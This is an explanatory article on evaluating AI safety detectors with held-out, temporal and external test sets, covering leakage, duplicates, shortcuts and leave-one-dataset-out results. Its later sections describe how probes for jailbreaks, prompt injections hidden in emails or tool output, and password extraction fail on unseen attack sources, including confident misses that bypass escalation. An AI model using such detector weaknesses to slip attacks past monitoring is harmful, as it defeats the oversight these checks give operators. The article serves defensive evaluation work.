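# Held-out, temporal and external test sets for evaluating AI safety properties

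## What does a held-out test set measure?

A held-out test set is a collection of cases that the builders of a machine-learning system keep out of training and tuning and use only to measure the finished system. A system can memorise the examples it learned from, so a high score on those examples is poor evidence of how it will perform on new ones. AI developers also use held-out test sets to support claims about safety properties, which are measurable features of a system that bear on harm, such as whether it refuses dangerous requests, deceives users or blocks malicious prompts. For example, a developer might report that a filter catches 95% of attempts to misuse a chatbot. That figure comes from a test on some hundreds or thousands of prompts, and how well it predicts the filter's performance on other prompts depends on how the test prompts were collected.

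### Training, tuning and test data

Building such a system takes three sets of data. An algorithm uses the training data to adjust the system's internal numbers until its outputs match the right answers. Developers then use tuning data, often called validation data, to make the remaining choices, such as which of several trained versions to keep. Test data come last and should not influence any part of building the system.

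Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind followed this division in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, when they built detectors for requests for help with cyberattacks. A detector is a model trained to flag unsafe inputs, outputs or internal states of another model. The team worked mainly with probes, which are simple detectors that read the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes a prompt. They trained each design 100 times from different random starting points, kept the version with the lowest error on the tuning data, set its alarm level on the same data, and only then measured it on the test prompts. No prompt appeared in more than one of the three sets. The version with the best test result often did much better on the test data than the version chosen on the tuning data, so choosing by test result would have inflated the reported performance.

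Most developers get their test data from a random split, which assigns each case in one pool to training or test by chance. In five-fold cross-validation, the developer shuffles the pool, cuts it into five equal parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once. The reported result is the average over the five rounds. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, prefer repeated schemes like this to a single random split, which in a small dataset leaves too little data for both training and testing. A researcher disappointed with the result of a single split may also be tempted to shuffle again. Collins and colleagues do accept a single split when a model is too expensive to train repeatedly, as is normally the case with large language models.

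Five-fold cross-validation tests five temporary models, none of which is the system that goes into use. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) proved in *Cross-validation* that, for ordinary linear regression, the result estimates the average error of models trained on other samples from the same population, and tracks the error of the particular model at hand only weakly. The usual error bars are also too narrow, because every case is used for both training and testing, which makes the five results correlated. In one simulation with 90 cases and 1,000 features, intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. Better error bars can correct this, but the estimate still assumes data from the same population.

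### The scores

Suppose a developer tests a detector on 1,000 prompts, of which 200 are unsafe. The counts here are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Safe prompts | 40 | 760 | 800 |

The false negative rate is the share of unsafe cases that the detector misses, here 20 out of 200, or 10%. The false positive rate is the share of safe cases that it wrongly flags, here 40 out of 800, or 5%. Accuracy is the share of all cases that it gets right, here 94%.

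A detector usually produces a score, and the developer picks a threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. Raising the threshold gives fewer false alarms but more missed attacks, so the choice depends on which error the developer considers worse. Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on an ordinary harmless prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Researchers use the AUC to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a detector scores a random unsafe case above a random safe one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

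All these figures depend on which cases went into the test, and some also depend on the proportion that are unsafe. In the table, 40 of the 220 alarms are false, or 18%. If the same detector, with the same two error rates, were run on 100,000 prompts of which only 100 were unsafe, it would catch 90 of them and also flag 4,995 harmless prompts, so 98% of its alarms would be false.

### What safety evaluations test

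Detectors are the simplest case. Their training data are the labelled examples they learned from, and any examples used to set the threshold or choose the design also count as training data.

Other evaluations test a model's own behaviour. The evaluator sends the model harmful prompts and reports the attack success rate, which is the share of prompts it complies with. If it complies with 30 out of 200, the rate is 15%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats this rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which has no definite value until somebody specifies which harmful goals count, how often each occurs, and what the attacker can do. The probability also depends on the judge, the person or program that decides whether a response complies. The paper likens comparing rates based on different specifications to comparing three-year survival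 under one treatment with two-year survival under another.

Training data is much harder to define for a language model. It includes the enormous body of text the model first learns from, the examples and ratings that then teach it how to respond, and the prompts from earlier rounds of testing whose failures the developer went on to fix. A published list of harmful prompts may also have entered the training data unintentionally, in which case it is no longer held out, even if it is labelled that way.

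A third group of evaluations measures how often the system does something it should not in real conversations or tasks. For this purpose too, training data includes everything that shaped the model's behaviour, along with any earlier user traffic that the developer studied and acted on. The test cases have to come from use itself or from something close to it. ARIA, an evaluation programme of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tries to approximate real use. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, it supplements tests of advertised performance and deliberate attempts at misuse with field testing, in which people use a system in realistic scenarios. These testers are not the eventual public, but they will do things that a list of prompts would not contain.

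### The pool and the cases met in use

Write P for the population of cases from which the pool came, and Q for the cases that the system meets in use. For a finished system f, define

Err(P) = the expected value of loss(f(x), y), with the case x and its right answer y drawn at random from P,

where the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Err(Q) is the same quantity with the cases drawn from Q. Let T be the share of wrong answers on n test cases that a random split has set aside. T estimates Err(P). A safety claim almost always concerns Err(Q). The distance between the two has a simple anatomy:

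T − Err(Q) = (T − Err(P)) + (Err(P) − Err(Q))

The part T − Err(P) is the luck of the draw, and statistics has a standard treatment for it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The standard error of a proportion p measured on n independent cases is then √(p(1 − p)/n). For the detector above, with an accuracy of 94%:

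- On 200 cases, √(0.94 × 0.06 / 200) = 0.017, so a 95% interval reaches about 3.3 percentage points either way.
- On 20,000 cases, √(0.94 × 0.06 / 20,000) = 0.0017, and the interval reaches about 0.33 points either way.

A hundred times as many cases make the estimate ten times as precise. But there is no n in Err(P) − Err(Q). If accuracy in use is really 84%, the small test will typically miss that figure by 10.1 points and the large one by 10.0. The larger test does some harm, in fact, because its narrow interval invites more confidence in a number that is ten points off. (A judge that errs systematically has much the same effect.)

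Some gaps exceed ten points. Kramár and colleagues deliberately drew their test sets from different distributions than their training and tuning data, and report the errors on each set separately. Their simplest probe, trained on short prompts, missed 14% of short attack prompts. When attack requests were attached to very large amounts of code, the same probe at the same threshold missed 99%. A larger test set of short prompts would not have revealed this gap.

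A more careful account of sampling does not solve this problem. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of the institute's document AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, meaning performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, meaning performance across the broader universe of similar questions. The distinction is useful, and intervals for generalized accuracy are rightly wider, but the similar questions still come from P.

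Can theory at least put a limit on the gap? It can, under conditions. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) sets out results that go back to work by Ben-David and co-authors, and in outline they take the form

Err(Q) ≤ Err(P) + D + J

D measures how far apart the two populations are for the kind of classifier in question. J is the combined error, on P and Q together, of the best single classifier of that kind. A random hold-out estimates Err(P) but gives no information about the other two terms. Unlabelled cases from deployment help estimate D: if a simple classifier can easily tell them from pool cases, D is large and the bound guarantees little. J is harder to estimate because it depends on the right answers in Q. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains why no method that uses only source data can solve this problem. Two deployment settings can be consistent with the same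 training data yet require different answers on new cases. For example, a security firm's policy might permit a request for working exploit code that a school's policy forbids. Data from a pool without such requests cannot show which answer is right in a given setting.

A random hold-out works well when the pool is a fair sample of the cases met in use. P and Q are then the same, so there is no gap, and the standard error formula covers the remaining error. Collins and colleagues therefore hold that a model built on large and representative data, with a sound internal check, may not need an immediate test elsewhere. The gap can also make a system look worse than it is, if the pool is full of unusually hard cases. We cannot tell from T which of these situations we are in.

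### Internal, temporal and external tests

Clinical researchers met this problem early. Their prediction models estimate a patient's risk of having or developing a condition, and Collins and colleagues count more than 600 prognostic models for covid-19 alone. A model that works at the hospital where it was built may fail at another. From the late 1990s on, clinical researchers developed terms for this difference. They use "validation" to mean the test itself, whereas machine-learning researchers often use it to mean tuning.

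*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual definitions. Internal validation tests a model on patients from the same population as the development data, by random split or cross-validation, and detects overfitting. External validation tests whether performance carries over to new patients, commonly from a later period (temporal) or another place (geographic). Collins and colleagues add that the two halves of a random split are not "independent", as authors often call them, because both come from the same source.

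In clinical research, *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (Ploddi, Martin and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms "development population" and "target population" for P and Q. A model built on patients in Manchester hospitals might be used in all UK hospitals, a wider population that includes the original one, or in general practice, where the patients are different people. Similarly, a detector built for one chat product might be extended to all of a company's chat products, a wider population, or moved to software agents reading strangers' email, a different one.

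| Test | In clinical research | In AI safety | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | Patients from the development population | Random split or cross-validation within one pool | Err(P) |
| Temporal | Patients from a later period, same or similar setting | Cases that all arose after everything that went into the system | Error in that later period |
| External | Patients from another hospital, country or type of care | Cases from a dataset, platform or team that contributed nothing to the system | Error on that source |

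Authors disagree about whether the middle row, a split by date, counts as internal or external validation. Collins and colleagues class it as internal if the developers make the split while building the model. *Prognosis and prognostic research*, an article in the same journal, places temporal validation between internal and external. *Prediction models need appropriate internal, internal-external, and external validation* (Steyerberg and Harrell, 2015) counts holding out the most recent third of the patients as a temporal form of external validation. For AI systems, the label matters less than whether the later cases could have influenced any decision about the system, including the choice of threshold.

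Clinical studies show that a model's AUC can fall on new data partly because the new cases are harder to rank. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 models for cardiovascular disease whose median AUC was 0.76 on their development data and 0.64 on outside patients. About a third of that drop arose because the outside patients were more alike, which makes them harder for any model to rank. A steady AUC can also hide errors in the predicted probabilities. EuroSCORE, a model for the risk of death after heart surgery, ranked patients about as well in 2011 as in 2001, but by the end of that period it predicted a death rate of 7.6% when the actual rate was 2.8%. If a detector's scores drifted upwards in the same way, its AUC would stay the same while its fixed threshold produced more and more false alarms.

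When data come from several places, clinical researchers can leave out one place at a time, train on the rest, test on the one left out, and repeat. This is called internal-external cross-validation in clinical research and leave-one-dataset-out in AI research. Collins and colleagues describe a covid-19 model that generalized well, with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.77 in each of nine UK regions. Detectors of malicious prompts have generalized less well. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.996 under five-fold cross-validation, but 0.912 when each dataset in turn was left out of training. The AUC on the datasets' official test splits was 0.997, because those splits came from the same sources as the training data.

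## How does a random split overstate performance?

A random split gives a fair estimate of Err(P) only if the cases in the pool are independent of each other and the test cases play no part in building the system. Real datasets often break one or both conditions. Information about the test cases then reaches the system during training or tuning, which researchers call leakage, and the score overstates performance even on P. Even without leakage, a detector can pass the test by using a feature that predicts the label only in the pool.

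### Copies on both sides of the split

Prompt datasets often contain copies, because people repost text and dataset builders borrow from each other. Fomin found 10.5% exact duplicates across datasets, all of them harmless text such as stock instructions and email headers. A random split doesn't keep copies together. If 80% of the pool goes to training and a test prompt has one near-copy, there is an 80% chance that the copy is in the training set. With three near-copies, the chance that at least one is in training is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%.

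Suppose that 40% of test cases have a close copy in the training data, and that a system is right on 99% of these but on only 70% of new cases. Its reported accuracy is

0.40 × 0.99 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.396 + 0.420 = 81.6%

That is 11.6 points too high as an estimate of performance on new cases. The inflation grows linearly with the share of copies, and Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) found nearly the same pattern in *Chasing Shadows* when they deliberately leaked test data into a language model's training. Leaking 20% of the test data raised the F1 score by about 0.08 to 0.11. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of target cases the system catches.

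### Several cases from one author or template

A pool with no duplicates can still contain related cases, which a random split can place in both the training and test sets. Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026), in *Do Encoders Suffice?*, trained small classifiers to detect harmful chatbot responses. They sent every question to 16 language models, so each question appears up to 16 times with different responses. If they had split the rows at random, a classifier could have learned which questions tend to draw harmful responses and used that to predict the label, ignoring the response. With 16 rows per question and 80% of rows in training, the chance that a test row shares its question with no training row is about 3 in 100 billion. Jeon and colleagues therefore kept all rows with the same question on the same side of the split.

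Other safety researchers do the same with templates. *Not Safe for All* (2026), an audit of safety filters for image generators, keeps each prompt together with its five dialect paraphrases. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, builds its items in "trap families", whose members share a core idea, and assigns whole families to either calibration or testing.

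Grouping requires deciding what should be new in the test. *The Model's Tell* (2026) concerns attacks that try to extract confidential text from a model. Each of its cases combines some protected text with a query. It has one test set with new text and familiar attack templates, another with familiar text and new templates, and a third in which both are new. A detector that had memorised the templates could do well on the first set and fail on the other two.

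### Choices made on the whole pool

Developers sometimes split the data only after steps such as filling in missing values or choosing which features to use. This can overstate performance, as an extreme, invented example shows. Suppose a developer labels 100 prompts by coin flip, so that there is nothing to learn, and records 10,000 meaningless yes-or-no features of each prompt. By luck alone, the best of these features will agree with the labels on about 69 of the 100 prompts. If the developer picks that feature using all 100 prompts and then sets aside 20 at random as a test, they can expect about 69% accuracy on those 20, but only 50% on new prompts.

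The remedy is to split the data first and repeat every such step using only the training data. *The Detectability Gap* (2026), a study of detectors for false statements by language models, does this within each of its five folds and reports that detection fell to chance when the labels were shuffled. Shuffling is a good check for this kind of leakage if the developer reruns every step with the shuffled labels. It does not reveal near-copies, because the copies no longer share a label after shuffling.

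### Hate speech from two users

Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, show how large the combined effect of these problems can be. They re-examined two leading hate-speech detectors that other teams had built on the same popular dataset of tweets, labelled sexist, racist or neither. They first reran the original code and got nearly the published results, then corrected one problem at a time. The figures are F1 scores out of 100, averaged over the labels.

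| Test | Detector with features learned on all the data | Detector with hateful tweets copied before the split |
|---|---|---|
| Original procedure | 93.1 | 94.5 |
| Same steps, using training data only | 73.1 | 79.6 |
| No user on both sides | 43.9 | 34.9 |
| A different dataset of tweets | 47.5 | 47.2 |

The first team had learned its numerical representation of words from the whole labelled dataset, including the test tweets. The second had included each hateful tweet three times to balance the dataset before splitting it. Arango and colleagues calculate that, with 15% of the data held out, a given hateful tweet had a 38% chance of appearing in both the training and test sets. That figure understates the problem because it counts all hateful tweets, most of which never reach the test set. Of the hateful items in the test set, 98% (1 − 0.15²) have a copy in the training set.

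Even after these corrections, the same users still appeared in both the training and test sets. Two users had written 65% of the hateful tweets, and a program that only recognised those two would score 87. When Arango and colleagues put each user entirely in training or entirely in the test, both detectors did worse than coin flips, catching only 15% and 4% of the hateful tweets.

Some of that last drop has another cause. The result comes from three ways of dividing the users, and in each, almost all the racist tweets in the training data came from one person. A detector trained on one person's racism may miss other people's because its training data contained so little of it.

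Arango and colleagues then built a better training set. They capped each user at 250 tweets per label and added hateful tweets from another dataset. With no users shared between the training and test sets, the detectors scored 78.4 and 75.8. On the outside dataset they scored 51.6 and 54.1, up from about 47, with half as many tweets. Even with users separated, the detectors scored more than 20 points lower on the outside dataset than on the internal test. In their extended version, Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2021) still describe near-perfect results as confined to specific datasets, most of them in English.

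### Later information about earlier cases

A random split also puts earlier and later data in both the training and test sets. Suppose a new jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get round a model's safety training, appears in March and spreads for the rest of the year. If a developer splits the year's prompts at random, the training data will include many examples of it. The test then measures how well the detector recognises a jailbreak it was trained on, whereas a detector in use in March would have had no such training. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) state in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* that when a model is used to make claims about the future, no test case should date from before the training data.

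### Features that reveal the source

Suppose a developer combines 1,000 prompts from source A, 90% of them malicious, with 1,000 from source B, 10% of them malicious, and the two sources are formatted differently. A detector that uses only the formatting, flagging everything from A and passing everything from B, classifies 900 prompts from each source correctly. A random split therefore gives it an accuracy of 90% and an AUC of 0.90. On a new source that is formatted like A but has only 50% malicious prompts, the same detector flags everything. It catches all the malicious prompts but also blocks all the legitimate ones, so its accuracy is 50%.

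There is no leakage in this example, and the 90% is a fair estimate for the pool. Researchers call a feature like the formatting a shortcut. Shortcuts may explain part of the fall in AUC that Fomin saw when leaving out each dataset in turn. The developer can check for this kind of shortcut without new data by computing the AUC within each source separately, which here would be 0.5 in both.

The best-known demonstration is a medical study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. About 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York showed signs of pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from a network in Indiana. The team trained a classifier on Mount Sinai and NIH images together, placing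 all of each patient's images in the same training, tuning or test set, and kept the Indiana images as an external test set.

The classifier had an AUC of 0.931 on the combined test set from Mount Sinai and NIH, and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking the combined test set by hospital alone, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861. A second classifier correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of images from Mount Sinai and NIH. It relied partly on the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

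The AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. The result in Indiana was no worse, so the classifier's performance seems to have dropped little at a new hospital. The 0.931 was misleading because the classifier's ability to tell two hospitals apart had raised it.

Zech and colleagues tested this explanation. They drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital and about 5% of them with pneumonia, and varied only how many of the cases came from each hospital. When the two hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the AUC was 0.739 on the combined test set and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC was 0.899 on the combined test set and 0.641 in Indiana. The shortcut raised the internal score. It probably also made the classifier worse elsewhere, but this is less certain because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and its figures could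 be off by almost 0.1 either way.

A later paper, *Ensemble localized patch residual convolution neural networks for pneumonia detection*, warns that results on a test split from the same source as the training data can be too optimistic, and also tests its model on a separate dataset, where it was 93% accurate.

### How common is leakage?

Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews that had found such errors in research based on machine learning, and sorted the errors into eight types. The examples here apply those types to a detector of malicious prompts.

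| Group | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test data not cleanly separated | No test set | Reporting accuracy on the training prompts |
| | Preprocessing on both together | Copying rare attacks before the split |
| | Feature selection on both together | Using all prompts to choose which activations a probe reads |
| | Duplicates | The same jailbreak in training and test |
| Illegitimate features | A feature that stands in for the answer | A moderator's note written after the attack came to light |
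| Test set not drawn from the population of interest | Temporal leakage | Training on June's prompts and testing on March's |
| | Dependence between training and test cases | One author on both sides |
| | Sampling bias | Leaving out borderline prompts |

They use "leakage" more broadly than usual, to include any test set that does not match the population a claim is about, even if the system learned nothing about the test cases. Zech's hospitals are one of their examples of sampling bias.

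The published survey counts 294 affected papers, the sum of those found by 22 reviews in 17 fields. The preprint, Kapoor and Narayanan's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), had 329 papers from 20 reviews. Princeton University's running list, also titled *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, suggests why the total fell. The preprint counted all 62 papers in a radiology review and all 30 in a computer security review, whereas the list counts only 16 and 22. Removing those 54 papers and adding 19 from two additional reviews gives 294. By May 2024 the list had grown to 648 papers from 41 reviews in 30 fields. One addition is a 2022 review that found errors in 39 of 50 radiology papers.

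Kapoor and Narayanan call their total a lower bound because fields use different names for the same errors, so no search can find all the reviews, and because most reviewers read only the papers and not the code, where many errors are. Both reasons are sound, but Kapoor and Narayanan searched for reviews that report errors, so their total does not show what share of machine-learning research has them. The revision of the radiology figure also shows how much such figures depend on what one counts as an error. An error in the test does not always make a paper's conclusion wrong.

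Kapoor and Narayanan checked how leakage affected results in one field, civil war prediction. They found 12 papers that had a test set and shared their code and data. Four had leakage, and these were the only four that claimed complex models beat logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the advantage disappeared in three of the papers and shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 in AUC in the fourth.

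### When the split is not reported

If a developer reports that a detector was 95% accurate on held-out data without describing the split further, the reader cannot tell whether the result is sound. It may be partly due to duplicates, shared authors, choices made using the whole dataset, mixed dates or a shortcut. Each problem has a different remedy and affects the score differently, so the reader cannot correct the figure either. Omitting the description is therefore a flaw in the report, even if the split was good.

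A brief description of a method may not be enough to reveal leakage. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, nobody could have found the civil-war errors by reading the papers. *Critical analysis on the reproducibility of visual quality assessment using deep features* reports a similar problem in research on rating image and video quality. It rebuilt the methods of five publications, mostly from the original code, and got results far below the published ones. When it introduced leakage on purpose, it reproduced the published figures for four of the five.

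Papers on language models have the same problem. Evertz and colleagues had 15 researchers check 72 peer-reviewed papers on language models and security for nine common pitfalls, including leakage. They needed a separate label, "unclear from text", for papers that gave too little detail to judge. Every paper had at least one pitfall, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls they contained. Sometimes only the team that built the dataset has the necessary information. The organisers of the second hate-speech dataset declined to tell Arango and colleagues which tweets shared an author, partly for privacy reasons, so outsiders cannot split it by author.

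*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which proposes a way to restore safe behaviour in models that further training has damaged, includes a short, useful statement of what its results measure. It says that its fitting and test prompts do not overlap but come from the same benchmarks, so the results measure "within-suite generalization rather than transfer to a different prompt distribution".

### When a random split is the right choice

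Kapoor and Narayanan allow dependence between training and test data if the claim is about cases with the same dependence. For example, a forum with a stable membership might want to catch further abuse from members who have already posted some. The detector will then be used on posts from the same members, so what it has learned about their habits is useful. A test that put all of each member's posts in either the training set or the test set would understate the detector's performance for this purpose. The same reasoning applies to a random sample of a product's real traffic, provided the developer makes claims only about that product and period.

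Random splits also suit choices made during development. *PromptShield* (2025), a detector of prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in text that a model processes), sets aside about 1,000 random training examples to decide which saved version of the model to keep. Its final results at very low false positive rates varied somewhat with which examples were set aside, so developers who need false alarms to be rare should try several splits.

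A grouped split can still be random. A developer can randomly assign whole authors, questions or templates to training or test, which removes the dependence between the two sets and keeps them otherwise comparable. Jeon and colleagues used folds of this kind, grouped by question, to train their classifiers and choose among them. After finalizing those choices, they tested the classifiers on 42,899 examples from two benchmarks that were not in the training data.

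## How do detectors fare on sources they have never seen?

A detector tested on one outside benchmark might score very differently on another. Leave-one-dataset-out testing avoids having to choose one benchmark by using each dataset in a collection as the outside benchmark once.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

In each round, the developer trains a detector from scratch on all the datasets but one and records its scores on the one left out. After leaving out each dataset once, the developer reports the result for each dataset and for all the scores combined.

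In five-fold cross-validation, the detector nearly always trains on other prompts from the test prompt's dataset, which holding out the whole dataset prevents. In Fomin's benchmark, holding out a dataset also leaves more training data. The largest dataset contains 15,000 of the 105,034 prompts, so every round trains on at least 86% of the data, compared with 80% in five-fold cross-validation.

The method does not remove copies that sit in different datasets, so the duplicates in Fomin's benchmark may have slightly improved the results on harmless datasets. It also does not stop a developer from tuning on the left-out datasets by comparing several designs on them and reporting the best. For three of the four language models, Fomin chose which layer to read this way, so the results for those three are probably a little too favourable.

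### Results on 17 datasets

Fomin compiled 18 datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections, attempts to extract a secret password, and ordinary emails and instructions. About 47% of the prompts are malicious. Two datasets use the same password game, so Fomin merged them for this test, leaving 17. The main detector is a probe that reads the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open language model from Meta, at the end of the user's message.

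This probe's AUC fell from 0.996 in cross-validation to 0.912 when it was tested on datasets left out of training, so its chance of ranking a malicious prompt below a harmless one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Probes on three other models scored at least 0.998 in cross-validation, but on left-out datasets their AUC was 0.920 for Gemma-3-27B, 0.845 for Qwen-3.5-4B and 0.829 for Qwen-3.5-2B. Across the four models, the drop in AUC ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

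Six of the datasets come with an official test split. The probe did as well on these splits as in cross-validation, which suggests that they are not an independent check. The table compares its accuracy on these splits with its accuracy when the whole dataset was left out of training.

| Dataset | Content | Malicious | Official test split | Dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | Instructions hidden in emails, code and tables | 95% | – | 63.1% |
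| WildJailbreak | Role-play jailbreaks | 91% | – | 78.6% |
| jayavibhav | Jailbreaks and hijacked instructions | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| qualifire | Jailbreaks and role-play | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| deepset | Attempts to override instructions | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | Manipulated context | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| AdvBench | Direct harmful requests | 100% | – | 90.8% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests, some with context | 100% | – | 42.8% |
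| InjecAgent | Instructions hidden in tool output | 100% | – | 98.9% |
| LLMail | Instructions hidden in emails | 100% | – | 71.4% |
| Mosscap | Password extraction | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| yanismiraoui | Jailbreaks in several languages | 100% | – | 55.8% |
| 10k Prompts | Varied ordinary prompts | 0% | – | 92.4% |
| Dolly 15k | Ordinary instructions | 0% | – | 99.6% |
| Enron | Company emails | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
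| OpenOrca | Ordinary instructions | 0% | – | 98.0% |
| SoftAge | Ordinary prompts | 0% | – | 95.1% |

The Enron row shows what this could mean for a product. On the official split, the probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of ordinary company emails. Without Enron emails in training, it flagged 17.4%. (The two columns use different prompts from the same dataset, so small differences between them mean little.)

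The type of attack is a poor predictor of how well the probe will do. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, yet the probe caught 91% of those in AdvBench and 43% of those in HarmBench. Results also vary between language models. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the InjecAgent attacks, and the one on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

Some of the better results may depend on a similar dataset remaining in the training data. Fomin tested this by leaving out whole categories of attack. When both AdvBench and HarmBench were removed from training, accuracy across the two fell from about 71% to 45%. Fomin therefore warns that the method understates the problem when the datasets are more similar to each other than to the inputs the detector will receive in use.

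The overall AUC of 0.912 should be read with care because it pools the scores of 17 separately trained probes. Fomin had to pool them because 11 of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts and so have no AUC of their own. If some probes give consistently higher scores than others, the pooled AUC falls even when each probe ranks the prompts in its own dataset well. Fomin's narrow 95% interval, 0.911 to 0.915, reflects the number of prompts and not the number of datasets. There is also a gap without pooling. On five of the six datasets that contain both kinds of prompt, accuracy was 12.5 points lower on average when the dataset was left out of training. The sixth, BIPIA, is almost entirely malicious and had a much larger gap.

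### The same jailbreaks, split two ways

Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, found a larger drop with a different kind of detector. They pooled nine public sources and split the data in two ways, once at random and once by source. The split by source used four sources for training and the other five for testing. A simple classifier based on word frequencies caught 95.5% of attacks under the random split and 27.0% under the split by source. Gemma-2-2B, a small language model they fine-tuned for the task, fell from 97.1% to 66.5%.

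These figures cover only missed attacks. The test set for the split by source contains 3,196 attacks and 100 harmless prompts, so it provides little information about false alarms, and a program that flagged every prompt would get an F1 score of 0.985. Part of the drop reflects a change in the type of attack, because two of the five test sources are AdvBench and HarmBench, which Fomin classes as harmful requests rather than jailbreaks.

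The paper also reports a much higher F1 score for Gemma-2-2B on the five test sources, 0.997 instead of 0.795, after training on the random split of all nine sources. That split put 70% of the pool in training, so the model had probably trained on most of these test prompts.

The detectors often made mistakes with high confidence. Majhi and colleagues designed a first stage that uses little compute, decides clear cases itself and sends uncertain ones to a model that uses more. On the unseen sources, the first stage scored 72% of the attacks as clearly harmless and so never sent them to the second model. A system that relies on a detector's own uncertainty to catch unfamiliar attacks can therefore miss them.

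### Do shortcuts explain the gap?

A detector can take a shortcut on Fomin's benchmark by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. By Fomin's counts, a program that always predicted the more common label in each prompt's dataset would be right on about 90% of prompts. The dataset is also easy to recognise from the language model's internal activity. A classifier Fomin trained to do this was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing among 18 datasets.

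To see whether the malicious-prompt detector used this kind of information, Fomin examined its individual features. Raw activations are hard to interpret, so for this step Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the activations as a very large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. The detector gives each feature a weight. If a feature reflects something common to attacks in general, its weight should change little when one dataset leaves the training data. Fomin measures this with

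retention of feature j = the smallest value, over all datasets i, of (weight of j without dataset i) / (weight of j with all datasets)

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full detector, 1.9 when the detector is trained without dataset A, and 0.4 when it is trained without dataset B. The feature's retention is 0.4 / 2.0 = 0.2, so most of its apparent value came from dataset B. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 (44%) on Gemma-3-27B. The cut-off is arbitrary, and the Llama figure changes to 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with a cut-off of 0.7.

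When Fomin removed all 14 shortcuts from the Llama detector, its average AUC on left-out datasets with both labels fell only from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin attributes this to other features that carry much the same information and take over, and therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

A simpler possible explanation for the drop in AUC is that leaving out a dataset can remove a whole type of attack from training. For example, Mosscap contains the benchmark's only password-extraction attacks, so a detector trained without Mosscap is trained on no examples of them. It could miss some of these attacks even if it had learned no shortcuts. The two explanations call for different remedies, but the drop in AUC alone is not enough to tell them apart.

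### Seven remedies that did not work

Fomin tried seven standard ways of making a detector depend less on the source of its data. The table shows the change in the overall result on left-out datasets, in percentage points. All but the last were tested on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Remedy | Change |
|---|---|
| Penalise the detector for representations that reveal the dataset | +0.4 |
| Delete the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
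| Give prompts from small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| The same, but less strongly | −0.5 |
| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless prompts | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Set the shortcut features to zero (Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 |

None of the remedies came close to eliminating a gap of 8 points or more. Fomin did not tune them exhaustively, and the first gave unstable results from run to run, so a better version of it may exist.

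The second remedy is the most informative because it made things worse. It raised accuracy on LLMail by 21 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34. Deleting 16 random directions changed almost nothing (−0.02 points on average), so the loss came from the particular directions that the remedy deleted. The activations that identify a dataset also seem to carry some of the information needed to recognise an attack, so deleting them removes some of that information. Fomin presents this overlap as the more direct evidence about the gap, though not as proof of its cause.

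### Moving a threshold to a new source

A detector needs a threshold as well as a good ranking, and the best threshold can differ between sources. In Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out test, the threshold that gave the best F1 score was 0.01 for BIPIA and 0.73 for jayavibhav, so a threshold chosen using only one of these datasets would have worked badly on the other.

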